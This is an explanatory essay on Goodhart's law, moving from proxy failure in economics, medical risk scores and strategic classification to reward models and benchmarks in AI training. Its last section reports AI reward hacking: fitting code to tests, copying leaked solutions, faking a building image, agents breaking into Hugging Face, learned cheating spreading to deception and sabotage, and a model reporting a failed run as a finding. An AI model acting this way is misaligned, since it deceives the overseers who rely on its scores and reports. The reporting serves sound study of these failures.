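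A measure can become less accurate without making the outcome worse. When its errors follow a bell curve, selecting for high scores makes the measure less accurate among the selected cases, but the goal keeps improving. Selection doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. If the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the measure becomes more accurate under selection. Hand-washing is another exception, because its link with disease survived government campaigns.

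A commentary published with the article argues that the subjective impressions which metrics replace are often unjust too. Judging applicants by a flawed test score may still be fairer than relying on an interviewer's hunch. The theory of proxy failure can't show which is fairer, because it describes only the metrics.

The general claim is a reasonable warning about where problems may arise, but it is little use for predicting what will happen with a particular measure until someone has examined the measure's errors, the features it omits and how hard people are optimising for it.

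### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that replacing the proxy regularly can avoid the harm. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the gain in the goal from slightly more of it, divided by the extra resources needed. At $x = 4$ and $y = 2$ in Neth's example, an extra bit of beauty takes a quarter of the resources that an extra bit of happiness does, so beauty's sensitivity is four times as high. Switching the proxy to beauty at that point would raise the goal again, at least for a while.

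In their most favourable result, the proxy at each step contains the most and least sensitive features, and all other features stay fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that this procedure requires people to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each contributes to the goal. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The result also relies on compactness and on holding constant some features that nobody may be able to observe.

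A less demanding version puts only the most sensitive features in the proxy. This improves the goal as long as people update the proxy before the world has changed much and the process doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, no proxy is safe, because the process could destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness and still raise the proxy. The only way to guarantee against loss is then to switch the process off immediately.

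Protecting the omitted features may be more practical. If a rule prevented beauty from falling below 3 in the world that starts at (3, 3), maximising happiness would leave the goal at 6.58. Enforcing such a rule requires only being able to notice a decline, but the rule can't protect features that nobody has thought of.

### Stopping early

Neth also considers maximising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. People would need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult when the effects are delayed or something else changes at the same time. If a school's pupils lose interest in learning, the cause might be the test bonus or a new video game.

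*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule on AI systems that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every case, but the systems missed out on between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply a similar idea to AI systems far more capable than today's. They assume that the present world is much better than what would result from maximising an arbitrary objective, an assumption similar to Actual Balance. An incompetent system then does little damage, but a sufficiently capable one that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They prove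 that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

It is hard to know how much to optimise. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a set limit. They also regard severe failure as plausibly the default. The theorems don't establish that, since some of the cases they cover have no breaking point.

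Uncertainty about the breaking point can be a reason to stop early, because going too far can do more harm than not going far enough. In Neth's example, when happiness and beauty both start at 3, the ideal is to raise happiness by about 0.58. Not starting would leave the goal 0.58 below its peak, while going twice as far as the ideal would leave beauty at 1 and the goal 1.4 below its peak.

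## Prediction models with the wrong label or with subjects who respond

Hospitals, lenders and welfare offices use statistical models to score people, for instance by how likely they are to need care or repay a loan. Such a model can mislead its users even if it calculates correctly, because it may have been trained to predict the wrong outcome, or because people may change their data once they know what earns a good score.

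### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm. The algorithm's *training label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, was the cost of a patient's health care. Cost is a convenient label because insurers record it for everyone, and sicker people's care usually costs more.

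But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. A White patient qualifies with three illnesses, but a Black patient needs four. Every prediction is correct, so more data or a better algorithm would not close the gap.

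Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%. To get this estimate, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The estimate measures the size of the bias, and a new label would not necessarily raise the share by as much.

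The researchers also tested other labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker on a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the bias on one measure.

Cost would have been a sensible label for an insurer estimating how much money to set aside, but it was a poor one for deciding who needed care. A count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

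In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find prediction tools that use race or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, so a hospital could search carefully and still miss a fault like this one.

### People who change their data

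The cost algorithm misranked patients without anyone reacting to it, but people do react when they can see what a score depends on. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer.

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to sort people into categories, such as "lend" and "don't lend", when they can alter their data to get the decision they want. Researchers usually model it as a game in which the decision-maker first announces a rule. Each person then changes their features from $x$ to $x'$ if the better decision is worth more to them than the cost of the change, $c(x, x')$. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) extends this model to people who imitate their peers.

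Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true credit score is at least 600, and anyone can add up to 40 points by moving debts between accounts. A cut-off of 600 lets in people with true scores as low as 560. If the lender raises the cut-off to 640, only people with true scores of 600 or more can reach it, so every decision is correct. But somebody with a true score of 610 now has to move debts to get a loan they deserved anyway.

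The lender may not care about that trouble. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the standard definition of the decision-maker's loss, under which manipulation does harm only when someone who should be rejected gets accepted. A lender could also decline to decide on doubtful cases, for example by sending them to a human reviewer. In the model from *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), decision-makers tend to abstain more when people may manipulate their data.

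### Accurate scores and wasted effort

Charles Goodhart returned to his own law in a paper on machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a forecaster who fits a model to honest data, publishes it and then applies it to new people. The predicted outcome is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2,$$

and each person wants it to be as high as possible. In the simplest case, shifting an input by $a$ costs the person $ca^2/2$. People keep shifting an input until a little more would cost as much as it adds to their score, which happens at $a = b/c$.

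If the slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 0.6 and 0.2 and the cost $c$ is 1, people shift the inputs by 0.6 and 0.2. Everyone's prediction then rises by $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$, although no true outcome has changed. Each person spends half that amount, 0.20, on the manipulation.

The forecaster can restore accuracy by lowering the intercept, $b_0$, by 0.40, but the waste continues because each extra unit of an input still raises the score by the same amount. Anyone who left their data alone would now get a score 0.40 too low, so it is worth spending 0.20 to avoid this. Everyone would be better off if they could all agree to stop altering their data.

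Smaller slopes would reduce the waste. Ridge regression shrinks slopes by penalising the sum of their squares, normally to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. If it halved both slopes, to 0.3 and 0.1, people would shift their inputs half as far and gain half as much from each unit of shift. The overprediction would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 and the waste from 0.20 to 0.05.

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy will shrink the slopes less than is best for society. Once the intercept is right, manipulation no longer affects the predictions, so the forecaster has no reason to reduce it. At the penalty that gives the best predictions, shrinking the slopes slightly further would barely affect accuracy but would noticeably reduce the waste from manipulation.

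Averaging different models can also help. Suppose one model gives a slope of 0.6 to income and another gives 0.6 to savings. People would waste 0.18 under either model alone, but only 0.09 under the average, which gives income and savings a slope of 0.3 each.

The right correction depends on the cost of manipulation. If the cost depends on the percentage change in an input, as may be the case with company accounts, people with larger true values will inflate them by larger amounts. The forecaster then has to lower the slopes instead of the intercept. A slope of 0.6 should be cut to about 0.42, because people will inflate the input by 42%, and 0.42 times 1.42 is about 0.6.

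Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure for such corrections. For each candidate model, the forecaster works out how people would manipulate their data in response, applies those changes to the old data and checks the fit. This is Lucas's advice to model people's choices, applied to machine learning. The procedure requires the forecaster to know what manipulation costs. The simple corrections above also assume that it costs everyone the same.

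### Why it can pay to underuse data

In practice some people are better at gaming than others. Two pupils may know equally much while only one can afford a tutor in exam technique. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this case. The decision-maker wants to know a person's natural value, $\eta$, but sees only

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the person's gaming ability, $\beta$ is the weight that the decision puts on $x$, and $m$ describes how easy the data are to manipulate. Changing the intercept can't solve the problem, because a high $x$ may reflect either a high natural value or a talent for gaming.

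Suppose $m$ is 1, and natural value and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best intercept, the average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The part $(1-\beta)^2$ is the loss from giving real differences too little weight, and $\beta^4$ is the loss from rewarding differences in gaming ability.

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight, $\beta$ | Average squared error |
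|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts the original data | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits the model until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, using the data naively is no better than ignoring it. If the decision-maker refits the model each time people respond, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. It settles there because 0.68 is the best weight for the data people produce in response to it.

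A lower weight is still better overall. At 0.68 the decision-maker is using the data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also makes everyone game less, so the data become more informative. At 0.59 the benefit of lowering it further no longer outweighs the loss from underusing the data.

Sticking to the lower weight is difficult. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a new regression would give 0.74, and a decision-maker who adopted that weight would soon see more gaming. Competition makes it harder to hold the weight down. A bank that underuses credit data loses out to its rivals and, as one of many, does little to reduce gaming across the market. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition between colleges could therefore make admissions less accurate.

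The advice can reverse if gaming ability is valuable. A student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for later courses. In this example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the one refitting would converge to.

### Performative prediction

*Performative prediction* covers any case where using a model changes the data it is meant to predict, whether or not anyone is gaming the model. A bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may then cause the default. The mortgage default models that failed as lenders securitised more loans are a broadly similar case, although there it was lenders who changed their behaviour.

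*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the change with a *distribution map*, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data that will exist after someone puts a model with parameters $\theta$ into use. The model's *performative risk* is its expected error on those data, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines it:

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

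where $\ell$ is the error on one case, $z$. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal one is 0.59.

Many organisations regularly retrain their models to deal with shifting data. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that retraining settles require the model to affect the data only weakly, compared with how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Without this condition, retraining may never settle.

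*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates such a case. The refitted model kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the most easily manipulated input. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, its average squared error was 0.32 on its training data but about 8,400 in use, so checking it only against past data would have missed the failure. A model designed to account for manipulation had an error of about 7 both on its training data and in use.

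Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the definitions of stability and optimality to cases where both the model and outside events change the data, and work out when retraining can keep up with those changes.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people each week according to a prediction about them, such as whether they had a high income.

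They first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. The app offered randomly chosen rewards, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

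The researchers then fitted standard rules, which predicted people's characteristics from their unpaid behaviour, and robust rules, which allowed for the expected gaming. High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 US cents from the payment for each text sent. Texting less is easy, so the robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents. Outgoing calls are harder to change, so their reward fell only from 0.625 cents under the standard rule to 0.542 cents under the robust rule.

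Finally, the app randomly assigned people to one of the rules and either showed them its formula or kept it secret. The errors below are the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, across all predicted characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's. The robust rule's advantages under secrecy and for income alone were both too small to distinguish from chance.

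This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation can work outside a simulation, though in a fairly easy setting. The average payment was below $4 a week, and the phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The researchers' model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64, possibly because people don't game rules as skilfully as the theory assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that actual manipulation differs substantially from rational manipulation.

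An experiment like this is too expensive for most organisations, so the researchers looked for cheaper ways to estimate the cost of manipulation. In the 2020 version of the study, they asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The predicted costs correlated with the measured ones at 0.75 but were too low. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues used hypothetical survey questions instead. Using their model, they estimated that a rule for income based on the survey answers would achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement under disclosure, but a similar rule for intelligence would achieve none.

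### Gaming and real improvement

The changes in Kenya were pure gaming, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. But a borrower who pays off debts to get a better credit score may also become less likely to default. Research on strategic classification has therefore split into work on rules that resist manipulation and work on rules that encourage people to improve.

A score can reward both real improvement and changes that only raise the score. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants who retake an entrance test or choose easier classes to raise their grades. Studying for the test may teach them something, but easier classes probably teach them less.

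To tell gaming from improvement, a decision-maker needs to know whether changing an input changes the outcome. Suppose half of the 0.6 slope on the first input in Hennessy and Goodhart's example reflects a real effect on the outcome. When people raise that input by 0.6, their scores rise by 0.36 and their true outcomes by 0.18. A forecaster who deducted the full 0.36 would therefore underestimate everyone.

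One response is to use only inputs that cause the outcome, so that people who try to raise their score also improve the outcome. But many useful predictors are not causes, and this restriction would have left the app in Kenya with almost no inputs. A lender may therefore have to choose between the most accurate prediction of who will repay and the rule that best encourages people to become reliable borrowers.

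### Should scoring rules be secret?

Keeping the rule secret is the simplest defence against gaming, and the Kenyan results offer some support for it. When people knew only which characteristic would earn a reward, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula.

Keeping a decision rule secret doesn't stop people from trying to game it, and someone may eventually work it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied a digital lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. A lender that relies on secrecy may get no warning before a loss like this. Secrecy also favours applicants with inside knowledge and gives honest applicants no guidance on how to improve. It may also conflict with European data protection rules, which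 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

Companies often argue that disclosure would make their decisions worse. The method used in Kenya lets a regulator estimate the loss before anyone publishes a formula, by comparing the best secret rule, assuming nobody games it, with the best open rule. For all the characteristics together, the model predicted that disclosure would add about 36 cents to the typical error. The actual increase was about 35 cents, but the same model's prediction for the disclosed standard rule was badly wrong.

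Secrecy is easiest to justify against professional attackers, as in spam filtering, where honest users rarely need to know the exact rule. It is much harder to justify for loans and welfare payments, because applicants have a strong interest in knowing why they were refused. Even institutions with good reason to hide a formula seldom have good reason to hide the training label. Patients could hardly have exploited knowing that an algorithm was predicting their health costs, but their doctors could have pointed out that cost and need differ.

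## Rewards and benchmarks in the training of AI systems

The hospital algorithm learned to predict costs because insurers had already recorded them. Nobody has a similar record of which chatbot answers are good, so AI developers have to create one. They usually ask people to compare answers, train one model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly.

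### How a language model learns from a score

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It first learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. In the next stage, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to give every answer a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how people choose:

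$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, about 73% of people should prefer A. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training maximises

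$$E\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures drift. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Without a penalty, training would produce a model that always gives A. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is to give A 73% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 88%.

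Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers also use scores from other AI models. For mathematics and programming they can use automatic checks, such as software tests that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. These checks cover only what somebody thought to test. If the tests for a list-sorting program try only three lists, a program that stores the three answers will pass. A model that writes such a program is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend and would not approve of.

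### The experiment with a "gold" model

Researchers would need fresh human judgements at every stage to see when training on a reward model starts to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a small model's score, the proxy, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

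They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they had the language model write $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model itself in small steps to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ the gain in the gold score. The curves that fitted best were

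$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d),$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. The $\alpha$ terms describe how strongly the gold score rises at first, and the $\beta$ terms how strongly further drift works against it.

With the invented values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the gain is 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at $d = 5$. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

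Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, but it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because selecting on a score with such errors still raises the gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a shift away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

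Reward models withstood optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect on when the gold score peaked.

The gold model in this experiment stands in for human judgement, so the results leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want, as when a rater picks an answer that only looks correct. The gold and proxy models also had the same basic design, and may have shared errors that people would not make. Gao and colleagues expected no active manipulation, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

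### How far a given amount of feedback can go

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion adjustable values, more than ten times as many as in 2022. They wanted to know how much drift a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the gain $\Delta$ in the gold score can't exceed

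$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A small $K$ keeps the model close to where it started. With a small $M$, the developer knows something about only a few answers, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ of them. The tighter of these two limits determines the upper bound.

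More feedback helps, but slowly. If $p$ is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second ceiling by only about 37%. Doubling the number justifies about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

Experiments using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons agreed with this. The predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fit almost as well there, so the exact shape is less certain than the broad finding that gains grow far more slowly than the data. The ceiling explains why gains level off but not why the gold score falls. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences, and they selected or reweighted answers the language model had already written instead of retraining it.

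### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking can be as mild as padding an answer or agreeing with the user because raters tend to like it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a model reaches the right result with invented reasoning, exploits the known biases of an AI judge, or interferes with the tests and tools that produce its score.

In coding, models that optimise for the measure typically write programs to fit the tests instead of the task, or copy solutions from places they were not supposed to look. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped one popular coding test in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

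On one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed, The Decoder reports in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A human evaluator could catch this by opening the 3D file. AI judges are poor at using such software, and their estimate of the share of freelance projects that GPT-5.5 had completed to a professional standard was almost three times too high. They did rank the AI models in the right order, so they might be adequate for choosing between them. Training a model on such a judge would be riskier, because the fake picture could well earn a reward.

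How often models reward hack depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found reward hacking in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see how its score was calculated on the research tasks. o3 is now an old model, and its rates are a poor guide to those of its successors.

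One recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for the answers. OpenAI has since built a new test modelled on the incident and describes the test in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that learns to cheat on one task can behave badly elsewhere, and that the bad behaviour sometimes survives later safety training. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely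 to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated tests. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in longer, more independent tasks.

The researchers also found a simple remedy, which was to state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by at least three quarters. This suggests that the spread depends less on the shortcut itself than on the model learning to do something that appears to be forbidden. Because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating, the result shows that such spread can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

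### Benchmarks as official statistics

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks do for AI roughly what official statistics do for an economy. Laboratories use benchmark scores to promote new models, and companies use them to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI also uses benchmarks when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

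SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known benchmark for programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier test. A model had to repair a fault in real software from a description, and hidden tests checked the repair. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

Some of the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular way of writing the repair or checked for features that the description never mentioned. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* puts the share of faulty tasks at 59.4% or more among those OpenAI audited. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, and these made up a little over a quarter of the total, so the audit established faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark.

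The other problem was that the answers had leaked. The tasks came from public software projects, and models learn from public text. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. Leakage can change which model ranks higher. A model that solves 60% of unfamiliar tasks, but has memorised the answers to half the benchmark, will score 80% and beat a better model that solves 70% and has memorised nothing.

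OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but problems with it also emerged within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One review, by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 flawed tasks, and another, by five software developers, found 249. In one task, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

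A score of 80% alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated. It would be suspicious if every flaw made a task impossible, because a model could then not score much above 73% without cheating. But some of the flawed tests were too lenient, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

OpenAI was in an awkward position because it was judging a test on which it competes, like a government that calculates its own GDP. The Decoder points out that calling a benchmark contaminated can also cast doubt on rivals' scores. But OpenAI had created the first benchmark and endorsed the second, so both audits were embarrassing for it.

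Benchmarks also become less useful as models learn to do the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of hacking skill. Such tests can no longer separate the best models, but the models have gained the skills the tests were meant to measure.

Replacing old tests changes the rankings. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week in September 2026. Although neither model had changed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 under the old version, led by 57 to 55 under the next, and tied with it at 53 under the third. Rebasing GDP can likewise change a country's total without any change in its economy.

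Quality control of benchmarks is still weak. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks for its October 2026 newsletter and approved one. It graded three as flawed and could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers, a list of the hidden requirements and a second score on the tasks that pass an audit. National statistical offices already publish much of the equivalent information for their surveys.

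### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It also gives models tasks from its own daily work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

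A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and the model reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have had to send the work back, however good the rest was.

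Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores and useful work can diverge. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they aim to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. Only this last reason involves optimising for what is measured, so the 17-point gap alone isn't evidence that anyone did so with GPT-6.2 Astra.

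The gap may partly reflect which work was tested. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, so a few of them can move the average considerably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues also rank Astra first on their own test of high-value work, but call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

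A single index hides differences of this kind, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on its software engineering part. A company choosing a model to write software should compare the software engineering scores or, better still, try both models on its own code.

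Rising benchmark scores have nonetheless reflected real improvement. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. At its launch in October 2025, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If laboratories had only been training systems to score well on benchmarks, their performance on work that clients would pay for should have improved much less.

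### Where the parallel with economics holds

The problem of incomplete measures applies almost unchanged to AI training. Software tests rarely check whether a program is easy to understand, so training a model on them encourages it to neglect clarity, just as paying teachers for arithmetic results encourages them to neglect curiosity. The theorem that maximising an incomplete proxy drives omitted features to their minimum applies less directly, because training never reaches a true maximum.

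Maier and colleagues list three reasons for that. A model of limited size can't represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the search for better settings stops before it is complete. They count all three as further ways for a model to depart from what its developers want. But developers also stop the search early to avoid going past the peak in the gold score, so not every such shortfall is harmful.

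Selection is the closest match. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves the same calculation as a charity's choice of the top-scoring project, and in both cases part of the winning score comes from luck or error.

In American mortgage lending, the shift away from the old data came from a change in what lenders were paid for, but in AI training the optimisation itself causes the shift by pushing answers away from those that people compared. The developer can measure that drift at every step, whereas a bank regulator had to infer the change in lending from the defaults.

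The biggest difference between AI training and economic policy is that AI developers have more control over the optimiser. A ministry can change a teacher's pay but not what she enjoys about teaching, and it has to compensate her if her bonus depends on luck. An AI developer sets the target and also builds the system that pursues it. If training goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier copy and try another reward, whereas Britain could not rerun 1980 with a different monetary target. Gao and colleagues could draw their curves only because they were free to keep optimising a model well past the point where it did harm, an experiment nobody would run on a school system.

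This advantage depends on the developer wanting to find the fault. Laboratories compete for customers and investors partly through benchmark scores, so they are in the position of a school being measured as well as the ministry measuring it. The conflict of interest has moved from the system in training to the company that trains it.

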